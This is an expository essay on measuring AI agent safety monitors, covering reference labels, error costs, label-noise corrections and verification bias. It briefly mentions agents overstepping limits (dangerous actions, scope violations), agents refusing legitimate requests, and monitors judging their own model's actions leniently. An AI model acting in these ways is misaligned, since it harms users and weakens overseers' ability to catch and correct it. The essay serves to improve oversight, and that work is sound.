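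Some products need two reference labels because they have two monitors with different purposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such coding agent. One monitor scans what the agent reads and, if the text looks like an injection, adds a warning to treat it with suspicion. The other evaluates what the agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions, whether they come from an attacker, a misunderstanding or excessive initiative. Scoring both against one label would count some correct outputs as errors. If the agent ignores an injection, the warning monitor should still have flagged it, and the blocking monitor should allow the agent's next harmless action.

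When an alarm calls a human reviewer, the target depends on the reviewer's job. An analyst who traces intruders wants to see resisted attacks. Someone who approves or stops the agent's actions wants to see attempted harm, and needs a reasonable share of the alarms to be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing A's 260 alarms would take 43 hours and reveal 74 attempts, while reviewing B's 180 would take 30 hours and reveal 90.

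Half of B's alarms are false by this standard, which is close to what evaluators find in practice. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors were on safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so reviewers couldn't separate them by starting with the highest scores. Reviewers who see too many harmless cases may also stop looking carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but users are unlikely to read the hundredth as closely as the first.

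A company may also use alarms to estimate its losses, which requires realized harm as the reference standard. Counting B's 180 alarms as harms would greatly overstate the actual 40. But if the company knows that 20% of B's alarms involve harm and that B catches 90% of harms, it can calculate 180 × 0.20 / 0.90 = 40. The same method gives 260 × (28/260) / 0.70 = 40 for A, even though A is worse at picking out individual cases. Both estimates assume that the monitor doesn't intervene and that its error rates haven't changed since they were measured.

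### Putting a price on errors

Choosing the right target still leaves the problem of weighing misses against false alarms. Suppose an alarm blocks the agent's action. Wrongly interrupting a run costs 1 unit, and missing an attempt costs 20. The totals are:

- Monitor A: 186 false alarms × 1 + 26 missed attempts × 20 = 706
- Monitor B: 90 false alarms × 1 + 10 missed attempts × 20 = 290

B would cost less than A at any positive prices, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. The prices matter more for deciding whether a monitor is worth having. With no monitor, the company would miss all 100 attempts, which would cost 2,000. Blocking every run, which amounts to switching the assistant off, would cost 900, so A's 706 is only a modest improvement. A would be worse than no monitor if a missed attempt cost less than about 2.5 times as much as a false alarm, and worse than blocking everything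 if it cost more than about 27 times as much. For B, the corresponding ratios are 1 and 81.

Using the wrong label in this calculation gives the wrong answer by a wide margin. If the company assigned a penalty of 20 to every missed *attack*, A's total would be 480 and B's would be 2,416. Most of B's total would come from 108 attacks that the agent resisted and that B rightly did not flag.

Weighting misses against false alarms also helps to choose a threshold, because a threshold that gives fewer misses usually gives more false alarms. Anthropic's blocking monitor has a quick first stage that wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. Together, the two stages wrongly block 0.4% of ordinary actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the first stage alone would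 be better only if more than about 3.7% of actions were dangerous. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the first stage alone would be better if more than about 1 action in 1,300 were dangerous.

Treating one miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms isn't absurd in this case. Anthropic explains that a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why its action was blocked and looks for another way. A missed action could delete a production database. But the break-even points are rough, because the miss rates come from only 52 real incidents. Counting each false alarm as a single retry also ignores the risk that frequent blocking could lead users to switch the monitor off.

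Some evaluators combine both kinds of error into a single score, weighted by how much each matters. *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that investigate security alerts, combines the share of real attacks an agent detects with the share of false alerts it dismisses. The version it reports for human analysts gives detection nine times the weight of dismissal. Such a score is convenient for ranking, but because it combines two rates, it stays the same whether real attacks make up half of the alerts or one in a thousand, even though the weighted total of errors would change enormously.

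### When some misses are worse

The weight of 20 treats every attempt as equally bad, but differences in severity can change which monitor has the lower weighted total. Suppose 90 of the 100 attempts are minor, with a weight of 10 each, and the other 10 are grave, with a weight of 110 each. The average is still 20. If B's ten misses are the ten grave attempts, B's total is 90 + (10 × 110) = 1,190. If all 26 of A's misses are minor, A's total is 186 + (26 × 10) = 446. A now does better than B on the right target, although the sensitivities and specificities haven't changed.

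That is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible if the most severe attempts come from skilled attackers who can make an action look routine. So evaluators should weight attempts by severity when they can estimate the weights in advance. The weights are partly guesses, and a developer could pick ones that favour its own monitor. Trying several sets of weights would show whether the ranking depends on them. If it does, the people who would bear the losses should choose the weights.

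### The case for one common label

If every evaluator chose a target to suit a particular decision, monitors would be hard to compare across studies. A developer could also test a monitor against all three labels and advertise the best result. Attack presence is an attractive common label because it takes little effort to assign and stays the same when the agent changes. Lord and colleagues themselves want standard disease definitions, partly so that readers can compare tests between studies and over time.

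The objection is right that comparing monitors requires a shared label, but only monitors that do the same job need to share one. A leaderboard based on attack presence would put A above B, and a company that wanted to block harmful actions would buy A when B was the better choice. It would be better to have a standard definition for each job and require developers to say in advance which one they are using. Drost and colleagues did something similar in their review when they named significant cancer as the primary target and indolent cancer as a secondary one, then reported both.

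### The Operational Validity Contract

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes a way to make those commitments before scoring. Gao's "Operational Validity Contract" has eight fields, written for monitors that read a model's internal state, though most of them would suit any monitor. For a monitor that blocks the email assistant's actions, the contract might look like this:

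| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the alarm should detect | The agent is about to issue a harmful action |
| Observability | What a rival monitor without internal access may see | The transcript so far |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The same user task |
| Timing | When the monitor gives its score | Before each tool call |
| Unit | What counts as one case when counting alarms | One run |
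| Comparator | The baseline and the resources it gets | A text classifier trained on the same runs |
| Calibration | The separate data and rule that set the threshold | Safe runs kept out of training |
| Cost | The price of running the monitor and acting on it | Delays, review time and interrupted tasks |

Changing a field in the contract changes what the study measures, so a result under one contract may not hold under another. With timing, for example, a monitor that reads finished transcripts can see the result of a harmful action, so its score is a poor guide to how well it would block actions when it has to decide beforehand.

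Whether false alarms are counted per step or per run is easy to overlook and can have a large effect on the false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor checks every step of a run and has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each safe step. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps of a safe run pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the monitor raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of these runs. For safe 20-step runs, the figure is about 64%.

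Errors within a run are unlikely to be fully independent, because an odd request may look suspicious at every step. The false alarm rate per run stays at 5% if the same runs set off the monitor at all ten steps, and reaches 50% if no run sets it off more than once. As Gao points out, testing more individual steps can't show where a monitor falls in that range. Evaluators have to count alarms by run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does this by treating an alarm anywhere in a safe sequence as a false alarm for the whole sequence.

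The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per step, and another reads the whole run once and has a 10% rate. The first has the lower rate, but in runs of ten independent steps it would interrupt about four times as many safe runs. To lower its rate per run to 5%, it would need a rate of about 0.5% per step, and raising its threshold to get there would probably make it miss more attempts.

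In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor's detection rate differed with the unit of evaluation. The monitors had to predict whether a small model would carry out an AgentDojo attack. The main unit was a case with ten attempts, and one alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. With thresholds meant to limit those false alarms to 5% of cases, a monitor based on visible information detected unsafe attempts in 2 of 38 cases. When each case had only one attempt, it detected 5 of 14. These numbers are small, but evaluators clearly need to settle the unit before comparing the percentages.

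A good ranking score didn't guarantee useful alarms either. Another monitor in the same experiment ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases. To improve results at low false-alarm rates, Gao also retrained a monitor that predicts refusals. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected more refusals and raised fewer false alarms. Gao calls this result exploratory, and a version for the 5% setting did worse.

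The contract can also show that there isn't enough data to set a threshold. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among a set of safe runs and wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of new safe runs will exceed it. If just over 5% of safe runs exceeded a given score, the chance that none of *m* independent safe runs would exceed it is about 0.95 to the power *m*. The evaluator needs at least 59 safe runs to bring that chance below 5%. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 suitable cases, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao doesn't count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

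None of the four tests met Gao's standard for a valid alarm policy, but this doesn't show that such monitors fail in general, because the tests covered few models and tasks, and two of them had too few cases. Gao also didn't measure the costs of review and blocking. The contract makes clear that these costs are missing, but a company would still have to determine them before deciding whether to use the monitor.

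### Should evaluators store all three labels?

Storing all three labels for every run would let people who face different decisions use the same test. Lord and colleagues similarly recommend that medical researchers report accuracy at several disease thresholds and, ideally, store the data so that others can re-examine it when the uses of a test change. They cite a review of 41 studies of artery scans, 30 of which gave no results for the standard definition of clinically important narrowing. A doctor who needs those results can't work them out from a sensitivity published for a different definition.

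A company might also change how it uses a monitor, first sending its alarms to a reviewer and later letting them block actions. With all three labels, it could rescore the old runs immediately. Together, the labels also show whether false alarms fall on resisted attacks or on clean runs, which call for different fixes.

The main argument against labeling every run in all three ways is the extra work. A list of planted attacks takes almost no work, but someone has to judge attempts, and checking for harm requires access to the environment. A team with a fixed budget may learn more from 1,000 careful labels of the condition it cares about than from 300 runs with all three labels. A table that shows the three labels side by side can also make them look equally reliable, even when one came from a perfect list and another from a hurried reviewer.

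Cost is a good reason to limit labeling but a weak reason to limit the evidence teams store. Teams should first label the condition that matches their decision, and they should name that condition before scoring. For every run, they should also store the list of attacks, the full transcript, and the state of the environment before and after. People can judge attempts from a transcript years later, but they may be unable to reconstruct a mailbox that the next test has overwritten. If the records contain private data or working attacks, teams will need to restrict access, which makes it harder for outsiders to reanalyze them.

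## When the reference labels contain errors

Even evaluators who label the right condition will get some labels wrong, and those mistakes change the monitor's measured accuracy.

### Where the errors come from

Programmatic checks rarely raise false alarms, but they miss harm that their designers didn't anticipate. In ScopeBench, which tests whether agents respect a client's limits, checking for a submitted flag found fewer than half of the recorded violations.

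LLM judges can err in either direction. The ScopeBench judge tends to report too many violations. When Caldwell and colleagues had an expert review 50 runs that it had marked as violations, the expert rejected 14. Other judges are lenient. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three leading models as judges of psychological safety in chatbot conversations. Claude marked 30.8% of crisis turns as failures, while Gemini marked only 9.7%. An evaluator who used either judge alone would not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

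Human labelers can handle cases that nobody planned for, but they tire, skim long transcripts and apply vague rules differently. A majority vote corrects mistakes that only a few labelers make, but not mistakes that most of them make, such as overlooking the same command buried in a transcript.

### How label errors change a monitor's score

Suppose evaluators have 10,000 runs, of which 500 (5%) are harmful. The monitor has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95%. The reference labels come from a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The reviewer correctly labels 400 of the harmful runs and wrongly labels 190 of the 9,500 harmless runs as harmful.

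Assume also that the monitor's and the reviewer's errors are conditionally independent, so that among runs with the same true status, one's errors say nothing about the other's. The monitor then flags 90% of the 400 harmful runs that the reviewer found and 5% of the 190 harmless runs that the reviewer mislabelled. The expected counts are:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
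| Monitor flags | 369.5 | 555.5 | 925 |
| Monitor doesn't flag | 220.5 | 8,854.5 | 9,075 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The monitor's apparent sensitivity is 369.5/590, or 62.6%, and its apparent specificity is 8,854.5/9,410, or 94.1%. The monitor catches nine in ten harmful runs, but it appears to miss more than a third of them when scored against the flawed labels.

Almost all of this drop comes from the 190 mislabelled harmless runs. They make up nearly a third of the runs labelled harmful, and the monitor correctly leaves most of them unflagged. If the reviewer found all 500 harmful runs but still mislabelled those 190, the apparent sensitivity would rise only to 66.6%. If the reviewer still missed 100 harmful runs but never mislabelled a harmless one, it would be 90%, the true value, because with independent errors the 400 harmful runs that the reviewer found are a fair sample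 of all 500.

*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) derives the general result that, if the test and the reference make errors independently, a reference with imperfect specificity lowers the apparent sensitivity of any useful test. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect for LLM labels on medical images. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, a diagnostic model that made no mistakes had an apparent sensitivity of about 53%. When 90% of patients had the disease, labels with a sensitivity of 90% lowered the model's apparent specificity to about 53%.

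Serious harm is usually rare, so evaluators of monitors should worry most about harmless runs labelled harmful. They can often recheck every run labelled harmful, whether or not the monitor flagged it. In the example, that means rereading 590 of the 10,000 runs.

### Correcting the monitor's score

Evaluators who know the reference's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the monitor's true accuracy from the reference labels. If all 925 runs that the monitor flagged were harmless, the reviewer would label 98% of them, or 906.5, harmless. The reviewer labelled 555.5 of them harmless, which is 351 fewer. Each harmful run in the group lowers the expected number by 0.78, because the reviewer labels 98% of harmless runs harmless but only 20% of harmful ones. The group must therefore contain 351/0.78 = 450 harmful runs.

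The same reasoning applied to all 10,000 runs gives (9,800 − 9,410)/0.78 = 500 harmful runs. The monitor flagged 450 of the 500, a sensitivity of 90%. Since 0.78 appears in both calculations, it cancels out:

Corrected sensitivity = (flagged runs × reference specificity − flagged runs labelled harmless) / (runs labelled harmful − all runs × (1 − reference specificity))

= (925 × 0.98 − 555.5) / (590 − 10,000 × 0.02) = 351/390 = 90%

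For specificity, the argument starts from the unflagged runs and asks how many the reviewer would label harmful if they were all harmful:

Corrected specificity = (unflagged runs × reference sensitivity − unflagged runs labelled harmful) / (all runs × reference sensitivity − runs labelled harmful)

= (9,075 × 0.80 − 220.5) / (10,000 × 0.80 − 590) = 7,039.5/7,410 = 95%

Statisticians call these formulas the Staquet correction. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) show in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* that they are equivalent to a pair by Gart and Buck that looks different. They also apply the correction to a cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV. The reference was a biopsy with an estimated sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89% and its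 estimated specificity from 89% to 96%. A rival correction by Brenner gave a sensitivity of 50% on the same data, and it did worse than the Staquet correction in simulations with known true values and independent errors.

The correction works well only if the evaluator knows the reference's error rates accurately. In the example, the reviewer's specificity is 98%. An evaluator who believed it was 99% would calculate a sensitivity of 74% for the monitor, and one who believed it was 97% would get an impossible 118%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that impossible values can appear when fewer than 10% of cases have the condition, as is likely in most tests of monitors. A mistake about the reviewer's sensitivity matters less here, because that figure isn't in the formula for the monitor's sensitivity, and using 70% instead of 80% changes the monitor's corrected specificity by less than one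 percentage point.

### When the monitor and the reference make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail is that the monitor and the reviewer make errors independently. Suppose the reviewer never labels a harmless run harmful but misses 100 of the 500 harmful ones, and all 50 of the monitor's misses are among those 100. The monitor's true sensitivity is 90%, but it flags all 400 runs labelled harmful, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. The Staquet correction also gives 100%, because it assumes independent errors. If the monitor and the reviewer both missed the same kind of disguised command, the table would not be enough to detect it.

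*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) cites a 1990 result by Valenstein that a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity are higher than the true values when its errors are highly correlated with the reference test's errors. Independent label errors lower the score instead, so an evaluator who doesn't know how closely the errors are correlated can't tell whether a monitor's score is too low or too high.

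Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Using more accurate models as judges therefore won't necessarily make their errors more independent.

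*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel of LLM judges. Nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in product labelling, where 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

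The worked example shows how correlations of this size could change a monitor's score. Each row below uses the same monitor, which has a true sensitivity of 90%, and a reference that finds 80% of harmful runs. The correlations apply separately within the harmful runs and within the harmless runs.

| Correlation between errors | Apparent sensitivity if the reference never mislabels harmless runs | Apparent sensitivity if it mislabels 2% of them |
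|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90% | 63% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 95% | 83% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 98% | 94% |

If the reference is a judge that mislabels 2% of harmless runs, the monitor would look worse than it is when the judge comes from a different family, and better when the judge comes from its own. The Staquet correction would turn the 83% into 120%, so an impossible result can mean that the monitor and judge share errors, as well as that the error rates used in the correction are wrong. These correlations come from labelling products and may not hold for harmful runs, but they are large enough that a score from a related judge is weak evidence that a monitor works.

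Choosing a judge from another developer should help, though a correlation of 0.34 is still far from independence. Using different evidence would probably help more. If the monitor reads the transcript, misleading text that causes it to make errors is less likely to cause the same errors in a reference based on server logs. Evaluators should also avoid scoring a monitor against the judge that supplied its training labels, since the monitor may have learned that judge's mistakes.

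A judge from the same model family as the *agent* causes a different problem, because it may judge the agent too leniently. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found modest leniency towards models from the judge's own family after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the effect across the wider research as real but small and uneven. In one of the studies it cites, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine did the opposite.

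The evidence is more worrying for monitors that check their own model's work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged the same action more leniently when the context implied that they had taken it. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions.

### Correcting a rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate how frequently an agent attempts harm, without scoring any monitor. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, adjusts such a rate for the judge's errors:

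Corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reviewer in the worked example labelled 5.9% of the runs harmful. The correction gives (0.059 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.039/0.78 = 5%, which is the true rate. The correction subtracts the false positives expected if every run were harmless, then rescales the remainder.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) recommend this correction for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. A judge as accurate as the reviewer above would overstate true rates below 9.1% and understate those above it. If the true rate were 20%, the uncorrected estimate would be 17.6%.

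Evaluators can use a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which they have to estimate from a sample with human labels. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and its labels give a rate of 30%, evaluators need about 200 human labels for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited judge labels.

The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. It is 0 for a judge that does no better and 1 for a perfect judge. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the observed rate. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points after correction when J is 0.78, but 11 points when J is 0.09.

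Such weak judges exist. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two judges on answers from two small models. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 for maths answers and from 0.09 to 0.53 for biology answers. It also varied with the model that wrote the answers. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on the other's.

This variation matters because evaluators can save money by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every agent. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the mix of cases changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler found that when this condition fails, reusing error rates can make the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. In one case, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

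Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people label a random sample of 500 runs and find 25 harmful, while the judge labels 30 of the same runs harmful. The judge's rate is one percentage point too high on this sample, so the evaluator subtracts one point from the judge's 5.9% rate on the full set and gets 4.9%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. By their formulas, 500 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge in the example would give a 95% margin of about ±1.6 points with prediction-powered inference and ±1.9 with Rogan-Gladen. The 500 human labels alone would also give ±1.9, so in this case the Rogan-Gladen correction would gain nothing from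 the judge. PPI++, a refinement that adjusts how much weight the judge gets, would reduce the margin to about ±1.4. Fiedler also found that PPI++ held up better with weak judges. But it generally needs new human labels for each agent, which removes much of the saving.

When human labels are very scarce, evaluators can restrict the judge's estimated error rates to plausible ranges. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate a range for each error rate from the human labels and keep the final estimates inside it. This introduces some bias but reduces random error. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

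### ScopeBench with and without the correction

ScopeBench shows how much the correction can change a published result. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted the forbidden flag in 17 of its 180 runs, or 9.4%, and the judge reported violations in 37 of the other 163, or 22.7%. If every verdict is correct, the adherence rate is 126/180, or 70.0%.

Based on an expert's check of a sample, the judge's estimated sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 90.5% on runs without a submitted flag. The corrected violation rate among those 163 runs is (0.227 + 0.905 − 1)/(1 + 0.905 − 1), or 14.6%, which is about 24 violations instead of the judge's 37. Adding the 17 proven violations gives about 41 in 180 runs, so adherence rises to 77.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.2% to 90.8%.

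The judge reported violations in 9.3% of Trinity-Large-Thinking's runs without a submitted flag, slightly below the 9.5% expected from false alarms if none of those runs contained a violation. The formula therefore gives a negative violation rate. Caldwell and colleagues set it to zero, which raises adherence from 86.7% to 95.6%. Some of the judge's 16 reports on Trinity may still be correct, because the specificity is an estimate and may differ between agents. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly keep the uncorrected rates as their main result and use the corrected ones to show how much judge error could affect it.

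The correction also can't identify which of the 37 reports on Opus 4.8 were mistaken. Anyone scoring a monitor on those runs would still have to use the original labels and then correct the score.

### Combining several references

Evaluators can use a fixed rule to combine the results of several imperfect tests into one label. Medical researchers call this a composite reference standard. An any-positive rule labels a run harmful if at least one test is positive, while an all-positive rule requires every test to be positive.

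Suppose two reviewers label the 10,000 runs, each with the same accuracy as before, and that all errors are independent. The monitor's true sensitivity is still 90% and its true specificity 95%:

| Label | Harmful runs found | Harmless runs mislabelled | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 400 of 500 | 190 | 62.6% | 94.1% |
| Any-positive | 480 of 500 | 376 | 52.7% | 94.8% |
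| All-positive | 320 of 500 | 4 | 89.0% | 93.4% |

The any-positive rule finds nearly all the harm but understates the monitor's sensitivity even more than a single reviewer's labels do. The all-positive rule misses more than a third of the harm but gives almost the right sensitivity. That estimate could become too high if the reviewers agree mainly on blatant cases, because the monitor would probably find those easier to catch too.

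An any-positive rule is safer when at least one component almost never raises a false alarm. ScopeBench uses such a rule, counting a violation if the agent submitted the flag or the judge reported a violation. Checking for the flag adds no false positives as long as the tasks work as designed, and it ensures that a proven violation counts even if the judge misses it.

The composite must exclude the monitor being evaluated. If the monitor's verdict helps decide the label, the monitor is partly being compared with itself, which researchers call incorporation bias. In the single-reviewer example, including the monitor in an any-positive label would make every alarm correct by definition, so the monitor's specificity would be 100%. Including it in an all-positive label would make its sensitivity 100%. The same bias can arise less visibly if reviewers see the monitor's score before they decide.

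A related mistake is to recheck only the runs where the monitor and the reference disagree, a practice called discrepancy analysis. It directs effort to doubtful cases, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note in their 2019 review that researchers typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. In the earlier example, the monitor and the reviewer missed the same 50 harmful runs. Because they agreed on those runs, nobody would recheck them, and the monitor's measured sensitivity would stay at 100% even if the second reviewer were perfect.

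*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents cross safety limits or refuse legitimate requests in long conversations, and it ranks the evidence used to label them. Code first checks permissions, tool calls and changes to the environment. LLM judges answer only the questions that the code can't settle, such as whether a refusal was justified, and people review cases where the judges disagree or have low confidence. If the logs show that an agent shared a restricted file, the label stays the same even if the agent's final message is cautious.

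They then compared the final labels with labels from parts of this process:

| Evidence used | Agreement with final label | Unsafe runs missed | Unjustified refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's final response | 71% | 22% | 18% |
| LLM judges | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| Programmatic checks | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| Checks and judges | 96% | 3% | 4% |

The checks found unsafe actions better than the judges did, but the judges were better at recognizing unjustified refusals. Reading only the agent's last message was by far the worst option.

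The 96% doesn't measure accuracy, because the checks and judges helped produce the final labels. Any mistake that survived to the end counts as agreement. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that the full process isn't an independent standard. To learn how often the process is right, they would need people to label a sample of runs without seeing its output.

### Error or disagreement

All these corrections assume that each run has one true label. This assumption holds when a reviewer overlooks a command in a log, but not when two people see the same command and disagree about whether it was harmful.

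A study of medical labelling shows how disagreement over reference labels can change a result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from a deliberately imperfect AI and once without. When the students' answers were scored against the labels in a public database, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. They then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the images independently and settle their differences in a meeting. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. Against the panel's labels for the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was not significant in the main analysis.

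Baltay and colleagues found no sign in their images that the AI had learned the database's mistakes, even though it was trained on labels from the same source. The AI matched the database label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with the database, and on 82% of the rest. Most of the apparent benefit of seeing the AI's answer came from the 23 indeterminate images, where it raised accuracy against the database labels by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the other images.

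The study also does not show that the panel was right. Its members agreed only slightly when they first graded the images independently (Fleiss' kappa of 0.18), and their grades tended to be higher than the database's. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the benefit of AI help was unstable across two expert standards.

Evaluators can often separate errors from disagreement by returning disputed runs to the people who labelled them, along with the full logs and each other's reasons but not the monitor's verdict. If someone says "I missed that command", the original label was an error. If they accept the same facts and still disagree, the problem lies in how the label is defined.

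ScopeBench shows why this distinction matters when measuring a judge. On 100 runs that five people had labelled, the judge's specificity was 65.4% against the majority view. But one or two of the five had also called eight of the judge's nine false positives violations. The judge matched the labellers on 67 of the 68 runs where all five agreed. Its low specificity therefore comes mostly from disputed runs, and correcting for it as if the judge had been careless would treat the majority's view of every disputed run as fact.

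Evaluators can give disputed runs a third label instead of forcing each one into harmful or harmless. They can then score the monitor three times, once without those runs, once counting them all as harmful and once counting them all as harmless. When Baltay and colleagues did this with their indeterminate images, the AI's benefit was not significant in any of the three main analyses, but the kind of mistake students made when they wrongly trusted the AI changed. Every such mistake was a missed case of arthritis when the indeterminate images counted as diseased, while about 70% were false alarms when the images counted as healthy.

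## When only some runs are checked

Once an agent is in everyday use, people mostly read the runs its monitor flagged. They find out which alarms were false but rarely see the harmful runs the monitor missed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion "verification bias."

Suppose the email assistant completes 10,000 runs, of which 200 are harmful. The monitor only records its alarms, so it doesn't prevent any of the harm. It flags 160 of the harmful runs and 490 harmless ones. Reviewers read all 650 flagged runs and a random 10% of the other 9,350, and they label everything they read correctly:

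| | All runs: harmful | All runs: harmless | Reviewed: harmful | Reviewed: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 160 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 4 | 931 |

Counting only the reviewed runs gives a sensitivity of 160/164, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 931/1,421, or 65.5%. The true figures are 80% and 95%. Reviewers read every flagged run but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, which makes the monitor look far better at catching harmful runs than it is and far worse at leaving harmless runs unflagged. If they had read only flagged runs, the calculated sensitivity would have been 100% and the specificity 0%.

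Some medical studies check only the patients who test positive. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2 × 2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) discusses one such study, of a brush test for cancerous and precancerous changes in the mouth. Surgeons took a tissue sample from 243 patients whose brush test was abnormal and confirmed the disease in 93, a positive predictive value of 38%. Nobody took a tissue sample from the patients with normal results, so we don't know whether the test missed no cases or hundreds.

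In a breast MRI study that Antonijevic and colleagues also use, all 182 women had a biopsy, whatever their scan showed. Doctors found cancer in 71 of the 99 women with a positive scan and in 3 of the 83 with a negative one, so the scan's sensitivity was 71/74, or 96%. Nobody could have calculated this without the biopsies of the women with negative scans.

### Weighting by the chance of review

The usual remedy is a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the correction calculates the share of checked patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results, and applies each share to all patients with that result. In the example, reviewers found harm in 4 of the 935 unflagged runs they read. Applying that share to all 9,350 unflagged runs, which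 is equivalent to counting each sampled run ten times, gives 40 misses and 9,310 harmless runs. The corrected sensitivity is 160/200, or 80%, and the corrected specificity is 9,310/9,800, or 95%.

The predictive values need no correction here because each is calculated from runs that had the same chance of review. About a quarter of the flagged runs are harmful (160/650), and 99.6% of the unflagged ones are harmless (931/935). Sensitivity and specificity are biased because they combine flagged and unflagged runs, which had different chances of review.

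The corrected sensitivity depends on only four misses. If the reviewers had found three, it would have been 84%, and with five it would have been 76%. Finding 4 misses in 935 runs is compatible with about 11 to 102 misses among all the unflagged runs (a 95% confidence interval), so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 61% to 94%. Specificity stays at 95% across that range, because a few dozen runs barely change a total of more than 9,000.

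Weighting also multiplies reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly labeled 1% of the sampled harmless runs as harmful, they would report about 9 false misses along with the 4 real ones. After weighting, the 13 would become 130, and the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 160/290, or 55%. Someone should therefore recheck every apparent miss, which here means rereading 13 runs.

### When something else prompts the review

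The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that whether a run is reviewed depends only on the monitor's recorded verdict. So among unflagged runs, harmful ones must be as likely to be reviewed as harmless ones.

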